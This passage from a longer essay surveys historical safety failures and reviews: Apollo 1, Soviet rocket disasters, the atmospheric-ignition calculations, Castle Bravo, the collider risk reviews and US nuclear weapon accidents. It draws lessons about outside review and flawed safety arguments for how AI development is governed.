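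The Phillips review warned about the contractor's management, and it apparently never reached the top of NASA. Some accounts treat it as an ignored warning of the fire. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, which displays a Senate memo about it, says the review had little direct bearing on the disaster but proved that NASA had failed to keep Congress fully informed.

NASA's managers also pushed for speed as a matter of policy. George Mueller, who ran the human spaceflight program, argued that a slower pace would cost more because the payroll would run longer. According to Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*, he told his centers to "get today's work done today - and some of tomorrow's work also", but he did not want them to sacrifice reliability or quality.

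On January 27, 1967, less than four weeks before the planned launch, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing the countdown in a sealed capsule on the pad. Technicians had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at slightly above atmospheric pressure, in which ordinary materials burn fiercely. When a fire broke out, the pressure inside held the inward-opening hatch shut, and all three men died.

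The review board reported in April that a minor malfunction or failure had most probably started the fire, according to Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*. It called the test conditions "extremely hazardous". NASA and the contractor had not recognized the test as hazardous beforehand, so they had not taken adequate precautions or closely restricted combustible material in the cabin (NASA's *Apollo 204 Review Board Summary*). The board also wrote that a quick exit is only part of fire protection, because a crew in space has nowhere to escape to (NASA's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations*).

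Schedule pressure explains less of the Apollo 1 fire than of the disaster at the Soviet launch site, where everyone knew that a fueled missile could explode. The Apollo rocket held no propellant, and NASA had used pure oxygen in its earlier capsules without losing a crew. A slower program that overlooked the same danger could have run the same test. Haste probably left less time to question a familiar procedure, but more time would have helped only if someone had thought to question it.

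### What made Apollo's recovery possible

NASA flew no crews for more than 20 months. Engineers designed a hatch that opened outward in seconds, replaced flammable materials, and changed the cabin atmosphere on the pad to a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen. Apollo 7 carried a crew in October 1968, and Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in July 1969, five months before Kennedy's deadline.

Apollo's funding helped a great deal. The program received more than $2.5 billion in 1965 and over $3 billion in each of the next few years, so NASA could redesign the capsule while other teams continued with the rest of the program. In November 1967, NASA flew the Saturn V rocket for the first time, without a crew and with all its stages live, instead of testing the stages one at a time. Schedule pressure encourages merged tests like this one, but they are much less dangerous when nobody is on board or nearby,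 because a failure would destroy the rocket without killing anyone.

NASA's leaders also had the authority to ground the capsule and order changes from the contractor. They could halt Apollo for a long time because Kennedy's deadline applied to the whole program and was still 35 months away when the fire happened, whereas Nedelin's deadline was two weeks away.

The public inquiry also would have made it hard for NASA to resume flights without repairing the defects. Reporters doubted that a review board made up mostly of NASA employees would tell the full story, according to Apollo Explorer. In NASA's *Report of Apollo 204 Review Board*, the board worried that readers would take its list of defects as an indictment of the entire human spaceflight program. A U.S. Senate committee questioned North American's president in a hearing about the board's report and his company's role, and its final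 report covered both NASA's stewardship of Apollo and the contractor's performance (U.S. Senate).

Brezhnev led an investigating commission to the site the morning after the Nedelin disaster. He told the staff that the commission would punish nobody, and reportedly added that the guilty had already been punished. Such a promise can encourage witnesses to speak frankly, and the commission found the technical cause. It recommended more tests of the control system, a review of the order of launch preparations and better safety measures. But it also wanted the pad repaired within 10 to 15 days and test launches resumed in November, RussianSpaceWeb reports. The R-16 made its first successful flight on February 2, 1961, just over three months after the explosion. The investigators came from the party, the defense ministry and the weapons industry, all of which wanted the missile. Because the accident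 was secret, no legislature or newspaper could question why a marshal had been sitting on the pad.

The Soviet program did, however, halt crewed flights for 18 months after Soyuz 1. The technical investigation had some independence, since its leader headed a flight-research institute outside Mishin's bureau, and his team identified the parachute fault within two months. But Ustinov, who had pressed for the flight, chaired the overall inquiry, so there was very little independent examination of the political pressure.

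Publicity about Apollo 1 did not make the Soviet program more cautious. In March 1967, a month before Komarov died, Kamanin implied in an interview with Warsaw Radio that unnecessary haste had killed the American astronauts and that the Soviet program was not rushed.

These differences matter for the argument about AI because Apollo recovered from its failures even though it was a state program racing a rival. But a civilian agency ran it, and Congress and the press could examine those failures. A classified AI project might have as much money and authority, but it would need cleared outside reviewers to do what open hearings did for Apollo. It is hard to say how much those hearings contributed to the recovery, since the United States and the Soviet Union also differed in wealth and political system.

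### Why these cases do not give a rate

People study these programs because they had accidents, as they do the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, which often come up in discussions of schedule pressure. Hurried programs that end well attract less attention. Both of Korolev's Voskhod crews came home, although Siddiqi describes the two flights as highly risky, and the second, which included the first spacewalk, had no successful uncrewed flight before it. Apollo 11 met a political deadline, and Operation Warp Speed, the American program for Covid-19 vaccines, also succeeded under great urgency.

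Deadlines were also so common in the space race that finding one before an accident proves little. Suppose that 90 percent of all missile and space programs had a political deadline and that deadlines had no effect on safety. Three accidents picked at random would then all come from programs with deadlines 73 percent of the time (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). To measure the effect of deadlines, researchers would need records of launches, including uneventful ones, that show how much pressure each crew was under and which tests it skipped.

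## Small chances of global catastrophe: atmospheric ignition and Castle Bravo

The Nedelin, Soyuz and Apollo accidents killed people who worked on the rockets or flew in them. A nuclear weapons program could also harm people who had no part in it, and in 1942 a few American physicists asked whether an atomic bomb might kill everyone on Earth. They concluded that it could not, and later work confirmed this. In 1954, however, a hydrogen bomb released more than twice the energy its designers expected, and the fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Both episodes are relevant to the claim that security programs accept risks of catastrophe that other institutions would refuse.

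### How the air might burn

An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy nuclei. Joining light nuclei, which is called fusion, also releases energy, but nuclei repel each other electrically, so they fuse only at very high temperatures. At a meeting of about eight physicists in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller suggested that a bomb might produce such temperatures in the air, which is mostly nitrogen. If two nitrogen nuclei fused, the energy released could heat the nitrogen around them until it fused too, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

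Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at the Los Alamos laboratory, told Horgan this story in a 1991 interview (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*). He checked the idea himself and found it "incredibly unlikely". At Los Alamos, Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, whose calculations Bethe considered much better than his own.

Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out a full calculation in a classified report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, in August 1946. That was a year after Trinity, the first atomic test, so their reasoning may differ from what the physicists relied on beforehand. They compared the energy that fusion would add to hot air with the energy the air would lose. The gain per nitrogen nucleus is

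gain = ½ N⟨σv⟩Q

where N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimeter of air (about 4 × 10¹⁹), σ is the target area that one nucleus presents to another, v is their relative speed, and Q is the energy from each reaction. The angle brackets mean an average over all the speeds in the hot gas, and the half is there because each reaction uses two nuclei. With the report's values, the gain is about 0.42√T million electronvolts (MeV) per microsecond, where T is the temperature, also in MeV. At 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees, each nucleus would gain about 1.3 MeV per microsecond.

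Hot air loses energy mainly through its electrons. Nuclei heat the electrons through collisions, and the electrons give off radiation whenever a nucleus deflects them. Most of this radiation escapes because air is highly transparent to it. The authors called the ratio of energy lost to energy gained the safety factor. As long as it stays above 1, hot air cools faster than fusion can heat it and the reaction dies out.

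The safety factor shrinks as the temperature rises. It is about 2.5 as the temperature approaches 10 MeV and reaches a low of about 1.6 just beyond it, which the authors found disquieting. But they had deliberately exaggerated the danger at each step:

- **Reaction rate.** Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the authors assumed that any two that touched would react. One version of the calculation ignored electrical repulsion altogether.
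- **Energy released.** They took a high value of 17.7 MeV for every reaction, though some reactions would release less.
- **Energy kept.** They assumed that all of this energy stayed where the reaction produced it.

A bomb would also have to heat a very large volume of air, because otherwise the particles from each reaction would escape the hot region. The authors estimated that to heat a sphere of air 57 meters in radius, a fission bomb would have to use up about 1.5 million kilograms of material, even if all its energy went into heating the air. The Trinity bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. The authors thought a hydrogen bomb might be more dangerous, since less of its energy would leave as radiation. But in a fireball that large, electrons would also lose energy by colliding with escaping light, and the safety factor of 1.6 does not include this effect.

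The margin of 1.6 therefore applies to a temperature that no bomb could produce in the open air. Bethe (1946) gave the public a more realistic comparison in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The heavy casing and other inert parts of a bomb absorb so much heat that the surrounding air reaches only about a million degrees. The center of a star is about 20 times hotter, and even there hydrogen and carbon take millions of years to react, which is at least 10¹⁴ times too slow for an explosion.

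Konopinski, Marvin and Teller allowed that "some other less simple mode of burning" might be possible, and called for more work because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations". The physicist Gregory Breit reviewed the question again in 1952, the year of the first full hydrogen bomb test.

The Livermore weapons laboratory re-examined atmospheric ignition with modern computers in 1975. Its director reported in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel 1975) that researchers had simulated a 375-megaton explosion in air made far more reactive than real air. The reactions stopped after adding less than 2.5 percent to the bomb's energy. By then, physicists had also measured the fusion of nitrogen nuclei, and the results agreed with the theory Los Alamos had used. Livermore had an interest in reassuring people about its bombs, but the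 measurements came from outside its weapons work and anyone could check them.

### Who decided, and Compton's threshold

In Bethe's account, the question went only two levels up the chain of command. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon afterward became director of Los Alamos, took Teller's idea to his superior, Arthur Compton, the head of the Chicago laboratory. Compton drove him to a lake where they could talk in secret, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, which retells Compton's recollection. Compton remembered Oppenheimer speaking of a discovery by Los Alamos scientists, but the laboratory did not open until 1943, so one of the two accounts probably has the date or the place wrong.

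Bethe mentions nobody above Compton hearing of the danger, but in Germany Hitler did. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, recalled that Werner Heisenberg could not say for certain whether physicists could keep a chain reaction under control, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought that the earth under his rule might become a glowing star. Germany gave up on a bomb mostly for logistical reasons, so this does not show that telling a political leader made the program more careful (Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*).

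In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in *The American Weekly*. She quoted him as saying it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. She also reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than "approximately three in one million", and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan's addendum to the interview with Bethe gives the threshold as one in three million, nine times smaller, but Inside Science quotes Buck's own text.

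In 1975, Horace Dudley, a radiation physicist, repeated the figure of three in a million. Bethe replied in print that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and wrote, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

Bethe was probably right that no calculation gave three in a million. The 1946 report contains a ratio of losses to gains but no probability, and it isn't clear how anyone would have converted that ratio into a probability. According to Horgan's interview, Compton never saw the calculations. The number may be Compton's loose way of saying that the risk was extremely small, or Buck's misunderstanding of something he said.

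Still, with about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a threshold of a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would have meant accepting about 7,000 expected deaths. A wartime leader might well accept that number in exchange for a quicker victory. But most of the people at risk lived outside the United States and had no say, and the figure leaves out everyone who would have been born later.

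Bethe seems to have grown more certain over time. After the war he told a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely", as Time reported, and in 1946 he wrote that any improved bomb would need a detailed new check before a test. Some people at Trinity were also less calm than he remembered being. Enrico Fermi joked about taking bets on whether the test would set the atmosphere on fire. When the flash lasted longer than James Conant, a senior project official, had expected, his first thought was that the atmosphere had ignited.

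On the whole, the ignition episode weakens the argument against security control. A physicist raised the worst possible outcome, his colleagues took it seriously, and several of them checked it while the country was at war. But the project had no outside reviewer who could stop the work and no agreed rule on how small the risk had to be.

### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on March 1, 1954, the United States exploded its first deliverable hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. A caption that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* added to its reprint of Bethe's *1950: The Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) gives the expected yield as 6 megatons and the actual yield as 15, a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), a paper on the limits of risk assessment, gives a predicted range of 4 to 8 megatons.

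The fuel was a compound of lithium and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Natural lithium comes in two forms, lithium-6 and lithium-7. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the nucleus splits into helium and tritium, and the tritium fuses readily with deuterium. The designers relied on this reaction and treated lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium, as nearly inert. But a fast enough neutron can also split lithium-7, into helium, tritium and another neutron, so the bomb made much more tritium than planned. The additional fusion released more fast neutrons, which split more of the uranium around the fuel.

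Ord and colleagues call this a model failure. The designers understood the physics, but their model of the bomb left out a reaction that turned out to matter. The 1954 essay *Experiment in Annihilation* claims that an American hydrogen explosion in November 1952 had already released more than five times the predicted energy. If that is right, officials had a recent reason to doubt their forecasts.

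Around midnight before the Castle Bravo test, the people in charge learned at a briefing that the winds had become less favorable and at some altitudes were blowing toward Rongelap, an inhabited atoll more than 150 kilometers to the east. They went ahead in the morning. Postponing the test would have held up thousands of people and many ships, but it is unclear how much that influenced them. They expected a smaller explosion than the one that occurred, and may have thought that the fallout would come down before it reached anyone.

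Radioactive ash fell on Rongelap within hours, and children played in it. About 80 people from Rongelap received high doses, and many suffered nausea, burns and hair loss. The Navy evacuated them about two days after the explosion. A day later, it evacuated about 160 people from Utirik, farther east, where the doses were less than a tenth as large. The fallout also reached 28 American servicemen at a weather station on Rongerik Atoll. Many of the islanders who were children at the time later developed thyroid disease.

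The Japanese tuna boat *Lucky Dragon No. 5* was outside the danger zone the United States had announced. Ash covered its deck, and all 23 crew members had radiation sickness when they came home. The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. American officials blamed hepatitis, while Japanese doctors blamed radiation.

The two mistakes need different remedies. A thorough outside review might have caught the lithium error, but only a few people had clearance to examine the design, and they had mostly trained and worked together. Officials could have made a better decision about the wind using the physics they already had. Even a smaller bomb would probably have dropped some fallout on Rongelap in that wind, so they could have waited or moved the islanders beforehand. They left too little margin for error about the bomb or the weather, and afterward they greatly enlarged the danger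 zone for the rest of the series.

The boat's return made it impossible to keep the accident secret. According to *Experiment in Annihilation*, the explosion gave the public its first real look at the hydrogen bomb program. If the fallout had reached only the atolls, outsiders might have learned much less about it.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

Bravo and the ignition question have something in common. In both, physicists listed the nuclear reactions that could happen and worked out what they would do. In one case the list was good enough, and in the other it wasn't. Ord and colleagues provide a way to take account of this kind of mistake. Let X be a catastrophe and let A mean that the argument for safety is sound. Then

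P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

A safety report gives only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if its reasoning is correct. The actual risk also includes the chance that the reasoning is flawed, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe in that case.

Suppose that a report states a risk of three in a million, that there is a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw in its argument, and that the risk of catastrophe is 1 percent if there is one. The total is

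0.000003 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000103,

or about 1 in 10,000. That is 34 times the stated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. The dispute between Bethe and Buck about the stated risk then hardly matters, although it matters more if the argument is very reliable:

| Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed | Total if the stated risk is 3 in a million | Total if the stated risk is zero |
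|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 103 in a million | 100 in a million |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 4 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 3.1 in a million | 0.1 in a million |

It is hard to know which row is realistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals faced the scrutiny that leading journals do. Hospital staff get doses wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time, even though lives are at stake. Ord and colleagues suggest checking the theory, the model and the calculations separately, because each can fail on its own. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth failed because the physics of his time did not include radioactivity, and NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units.

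The ignition argument was probably more reliable than a typical paper's. Its assumptions exaggerated the danger, so only a very large mistake could have changed the answer. The designers of Bravo wanted an accurate prediction, so theirs had no such margin of safety. Bethe also argued that if nitrogen or oxygen burned easily at stellar temperatures, stars would have used them up. He treated this only as supporting evidence, because estimates of the temperatures inside stars depend on theory too.

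A second, independent argument can greatly reduce the risk. If it had a 10 percent chance of being flawed, the chance that both arguments were flawed would be 0.1 percent, compared with 1 percent for the first argument alone. If the risk of catastrophe were 1 percent when both were flawed, the additional risk would fall from 100 in a million to 10 in a million. The reduction would be smaller if the two arguments shared an assumption.

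One objection to this method is that it seems to forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of a mechanism by which the pencil could do so, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should act on it. It answers a similar objection about tiny probabilities by saying that the claimed chances of disaster from AI are far from tiny. If so, correcting for flawed arguments changes those estimates little. The correction matters much more when a developer or a government laboratory concludes that a particular AI model is almost certainly harmless.

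### The collider reviews

Particle physicists have faced a similar question in peacetime. Some people feared that two accelerators, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, could create a black hole or a kind of matter that would consume the Earth. Unlike the Los Alamos scientists, these physicists published their safety arguments before or soon after the machines began running.

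The basic safety argument for both machines is that cosmic rays have always struck the Moon and the stars with at least as much energy without destroying them. But particles created by cosmic rays usually move too fast to do much harm, while those from head-on collisions in an accelerator could be slow enough to linger. A paper behind the RHIC safety report therefore considered what would happen if dangerous particles formed in space, slowed down and ended up in new stars. It used the number of exploding stars astronomers see to put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation.

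That argument took about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument would have about a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed, far larger than the stated risk. The argument did have a gap, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. People can only observe a universe in which their own planet has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still found a risk of less than one in a trillion per year.

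Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that tiny black holes made by the LHC would not destroy the Earth, and all three would have to fail for a catastrophe to occur. First, the black holes would evaporate. Second, if they did not, they would probably keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made similar ones that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. Third, if they did lose their charge, dense stars would have captured such black holes and died much younger than astronomers observe, except in cases where the Earth would be safe for billions of years anyway.

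Even this review had some of the faults of the wartime work. Mangano worked at CERN, which runs the LHC, and he and Giddings gave no probability of disaster. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned odds below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference, but that physicists have published no figure for a black-hole disaster. It objects that the chance of such an estimate being wrong is much greater than the estimate itself. Ord and colleagues show that if society accepted at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of disaster given a flaw would still have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought the 2008 review should be followed by further analysis, but expected the LHC to start without it.

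War explains less of the difference between the bomb and the colliders than one might expect. Compton's reported comment about the Nazis suggests he would have given up the bomb to avoid destroying the world. Germany had surrendered two months before Trinity, though the war with Japan continued. The United States was not at war when it fired Bravo in 1954. Rivalry with the Soviet Union was a reason to hurry, but it does not explain the mistake about lithium-7.

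Secrecy made a clearer difference, because outsiders cannot correct an argument they can't read. The 1946 ignition report remained classified until February 1973. Tegmark and Bostrom could find the flaw in the RHIC argument because it was published, and some critics began to question the LHC's safety after physicists suggested using accelerators to test whether black holes evaporate. Open discussion also attracted poor objections, such as Dudley's, but his led Livermore to repeat the ignition calculation. Secrecy was never complete, since Bethe published his case before the formal report was written. Another physicist, Percy Bridgman, complained to him that the argument for running "even the slightest risk" looked weak to an outsider.

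Some of the difference is due to the era. In 1946 nobody had measured how nitrogen nuclei fuse, so even an open review would have had to rely on theory. Scientists also did not usually publish safety reviews of large experiments then, whether civilian or military. But officials could still have delayed the 1954 Castle Bravo test until the wind was better.

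## Nuclear weapon accidents and the demand for readiness

The Castle Bravo explosion was deliberate, but during the Cold War the United States also kept thousands of nuclear weapons in bunkers, on missiles and aboard aircraft. The armed forces wanted these weapons to work whenever the president ordered their use and never to explode at any other time. Specialists call this the always/never dilemma because many measures that help achieve one goal make the other harder. A disassembled bomb in a vault will almost certainly not explode by accident, but a bomber crew with 15 minutes' warning could not use it. A switch that blocks an accidental explosion also adds a part that could fail in a war.

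To keep bombs safe, American crews at first stored the nuclear material in a separate capsule and put it into the bomb only when they might need to use it. In the late 1950s designers began to seal the material inside the weapon, which made it ready for immediate use but meant that a crash would involve a complete bomb. The Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental detonation a "negligible factor", and in 1958 an officer told President Eisenhower that the probability "approaches zero", according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), a collection of declassified documents.

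The weapons laboratories were less confident. A 1959 study from Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the weapons' electrical and safety systems, described safety as "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages" as long as the military wanted weapons at high readiness. The study also gave the military a self-interested reason to be careful, because an accident could cause a public reaction that led to "disastrous curtailment of military readiness", or another country might mistake it for the start of a war.

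### The official list

The Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons 1950-1980* describes 32 accidents. Its definition of an accident covers unauthorized launches, fires and conventional explosions in weapons, contamination, theft, loss, and any hazard to the public.

A nuclear explosion was impossible in half of the 32 accidents. Thirteen involved weapons with no nuclear capsule inside, and three involved only capsules or other components. In March 1958, for example, a B-47 accidentally dropped a bomb near Florence, South Carolina. The bomb's conventional explosive went off and injured several people, but the aircraft was not carrying the capsule.

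The list has gaps. The department withheld the details of a spring 1968 accident in the Atlantic as classified, and it gave no location for most of the overseas accidents. Maggelet and Oskins (2014), in *How Many Broken Arrows?*, note that the department's 1968 list had only 17 accidents, and that the later list of 32 leaves out four accidents with Thor missiles at Johnston Island in 1962. The department had told the press about at least two of those at the time. The department concedes that an accident may be missing because the services' early reporting rules varied.

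Lesser mishaps don't count as accidents. When a warhead fell eight feet from a Navy missile in 1966 and was dented, researchers classified it as a "significant incident". The Defense Atomic Support Agency's *Accidents and Incidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (2023), an internal register from the 1960s, runs to 225 pages. According to the William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents*, a study in the 1970s found that at least 1,200 American weapons had been in incidents between 1950 and 1968.

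### Airborne alert

The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, kept some B-52s carrying hydrogen bombs in the air around the clock, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. On January 24, 1961, one of these aircraft broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, after its right wing failed. Three of the eight crew members died, and two bombs fell out.

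As the aircraft broke up, cords attached to the first bomb pulled out its safety pins, as a crew would have done before an attack. The bomb's generator started, its parachute opened and it completed most of the steps toward detonation. A switch that the crew controlled was still set to "safe" and prevented detonation. Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, later wrote that three of the bomb's four safety devices had failed (Arms Control Wonk, 2013). He described the fourth as "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" (KVPR, 2013).

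The second bomb fell without a parachute, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery. The impact turned its safety switch to "armed" but also wrecked the switch's contacts, which had to be intact for the bomb to explode. A crash could therefore move the same type of switch that had kept the first bomb from exploding, and the National Security Archive notes that this type had also failed in other incidents.

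One safeguard worked at Goldsboro, but the breakup of the aircraft had disabled three others at once, so the four gave much less protection than independent ones would have. Afterward, investigators urged the Air Force to speed up a modification, already under way, that removed the cords. The head of SAC had proposed scrapping them two years earlier because he found them inconvenient, so in this case the same change served both safety and readiness.

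The flights continued, and on January 17, 1966, a B-52 collided with its refueling tanker above Palomares, Spain, killing seven of the 11 people aboard the two aircraft. According to the Defense Department, the conventional explosive in two of the four bombs went off when they hit the ground, scattering plutonium, and a third bomb landed without exploding. The National Security Archive says the explosive went off in three. The Navy did not recover the fourth bomb from the sea until April. The safeguards against a nuclear explosion worked, but the bombs had nothing to stop their conventional explosive from detonating in a crash. The United States removed about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation. The chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission had warned of this kind of contamination in 1958.

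Two years later, on January 21, 1968, a B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule, Greenland. One crew member died, and fire destroyed all four bombs and spread radioactive debris. Again there was no nuclear explosion. SAC ended airborne alert that year. The Defense Department attributes the decision to the accidents, the cost, and the arrival of missiles that could survive an attack and respond quickly. Because those missiles had taken over part of the bombers' job, ending the alert meant a smaller loss of readiness than it would have earlier.

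Thirty-one of the 32 listed accidents happened by the spring of 1968, and only one happened in the next 12 years. This drop suggests that the way the military deployed its weapons greatly affected safety, though better weapons and handling probably also contributed.

The Soviet Union, by contrast, never kept bombers on nuclear alert, in the air or on the ground, and it stored the warheads for its early missiles separately, according to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025). It began to keep armed missiles in silos only in the second half of the 1960s. So a secretive military state in the same rivalry accepted less readiness for years, though partly because its early missiles could not maintain more. Podvig warns that hardly any documents on Soviet accidents exist, so it is impossible to say whether the Soviet practice led to fewer accidents.

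### Damascus

The last accident on the list began on September 18, 1980, in a silo near Damascus, Arkansas, that held a liquid-fueled Titan II missile. During routine maintenance, a repairman dropped a heavy wrench socket, which fell down the silo, bounced and pierced a fuel tank. The Air Force evacuated the area and sent in specialists. About eight and a half hours after the puncture, the fuel vapor exploded, killing one of the specialists and injuring 21 other people.

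The silo had nothing to stop a falling tool from reaching the missile, and the crew could not stop the leak. The warhead's own protection worked, and searchers recovered the warhead intact, with no contamination. The explosion prompted the department to prepare its list of 32 accidents, according to Unredacted's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (2013). The Air Force retired its last Titan II in 1987.

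The Titan II's fuel could stay in its tanks for years, so crews could launch it within about a minute. Keeping it ready also meant doing maintenance next to a fully fueled missile, much as the R-16's crew had done in 1960.

### False warnings

Readiness also depends on early warning, because a force that must launch before enemy missiles land has only minutes to decide. On November 9, 1979, computers at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a large Soviet missile strike. A simulated attack from an exercise had entered the live system. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, saw no missiles and canceled the alert within minutes. The Air Force later built a separate site for testing its warning software.

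On June 3, 1980, the screens again showed missiles, in numbers that kept changing and differed between command posts. Bomber crews started their engines. The alarm recurred three days later, and engineers traced it to a faulty computer chip that cost less than a dollar. The chip had put random 2s into a test message that normally reported zero missiles. NORAD redesigned the message and added error checks.

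In all three alarms, software or hardware failed and people caught the mistake by checking the warning against independent evidence. The Soviet Union had a similar scare in September 1983, when its new satellites reported several American launches. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the alarm false. Under the procedures that Podvig describes, Soviet leaders would normally have waited for nuclear explosions on their own territory before retaliating with whatever survived. This plan gave them more time to discover a mistake, so popular accounts that say Petrov prevented a nuclear war may overstate his role.

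### What Sagan found

Scott Sagan, whose comparison of normal accident theory with high-reliability theory began this discussion, used declassified records and interviews to look for accidents that had not quite happened. Several of his examples in *The Limits of Safety* come from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962:

- SAC fired a test missile across the Pacific from a base in California where it had just put nuclear warheads on other missiles. The test had been on the calendar before the crisis, and nobody canceled it.
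- In Montana, officers and technicians who were rushing to get the first Minuteman missiles ready rigged the equipment so that they could bypass safeguards against an unauthorized launch.
- Radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile on its way from Cuba to Florida. Somebody had been running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon.

The New Jersey mistake resembles the one at NORAD 17 years later, when simulated data again passed for a real attack. The similarity is some evidence for Sagan's view that the organizations learned poorly from their close calls.

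He also examined why a bomber was at Thule. SAC kept a B-52 circling the early-warning station there at all hours, so that if headquarters lost contact with the station, the crew could say whether the Soviets had destroyed it. This was a sensible precaution against false alarms, but it also created a new way to start a war by mistake. If a bomb had gone off in a crash at the base, headquarters would have lost contact with both the station and the aircraft at once, just as it would have in a Soviet attack.

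### Making the weapons safer

By the late 1950s weapons engineers were taking up the idea of one-point safety, which makes a nuclear weapon less dangerous in a crash or fire. A shell of conventional explosive surrounds the weapon's core and has to detonate at several points almost at once to squeeze the core evenly. A bullet or a fire would normally set off the shell at one point, which would push the core aside instead of compressing it. A one-point-safe weapon produces almost no nuclear yield if its explosive detonates this way.

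In 1968, after the accidents at Palomares and Thule, the Pentagon set numerical limits, which appear in the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990):

- If the explosive detonates at one point, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT must be no more than one in a million.
- In normal storage and handling, the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation must be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime.
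- In an accident, that chance must be no more than one in a million.

To meet the limit for accidents, Sandia developed a system in 1972 that isolates the parts needed for detonation behind a barrier. Electricity can get through only if two strong links close. One closes after a coded input from the operator, and the other after motion that matches the weapon's flight, such as spin. Tests suggested that each link would wrongly let power through in fewer than one in a thousand accidents, so two independent links should meet the limit of one in a million.

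An intense fire might defeat both strong links, so the system also contains a weak link, a part that the bomb needs in order to detonate and that breaks at a lower temperature than the strong links do. A fire should therefore disable the weapon before the strong links fail. This protects much better than a third strong link would, because the same fire could defeat all three.

Insensitive high explosive addresses the danger seen at Palomares, that a weapon's explosive will detonate on impact and scatter plutonium. Ordinary weapons explosive can detonate if it strikes something at about 100 miles per hour, while the insensitive kind needs 1,200 miles per hour or more. A detonation can contaminate about 100 square kilometers with plutonium, compared with about one square kilometer for a fire. But insensitive explosive has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound as the ordinary kind,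 so it makes a warhead heavier and bulkier.

### Why the old weapons had to wait

The first bomb with the new electrical system entered service in 1977. At the start of 1990, only 52 percent of American weapons had the system and 25 percent had insensitive explosive.

Some of the delay began inside Sandia, according to *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001). In February 1974, staff proposed to Sandia's top managers that older bombs be fitted with the new devices. Two vice presidents objected that this would suggest Sandia had made mistakes, that new weapons would soon replace the old ones, and that the money would be better spent on research. In November, another vice president, Glenn Fowler, wrote to the government anyway. He recommended retiring or refitting seven types of weapon over ten years, replacing four more, and meanwhile keeping them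 on alert only where national security absolutely required it.

Stevens says that officials mostly replied by asking for more studies. Two of the most senior, one from the Pentagon and one from the energy agency, reportedly got angry when they came to see bomb parts from fires and crashes. Stevens led the work on the new devices and admits that others may see these events differently. But in 1985 a presidential task group was also distressed that the government had known of technical improvements since 1973 and had not begun modifying weapons until 1984.

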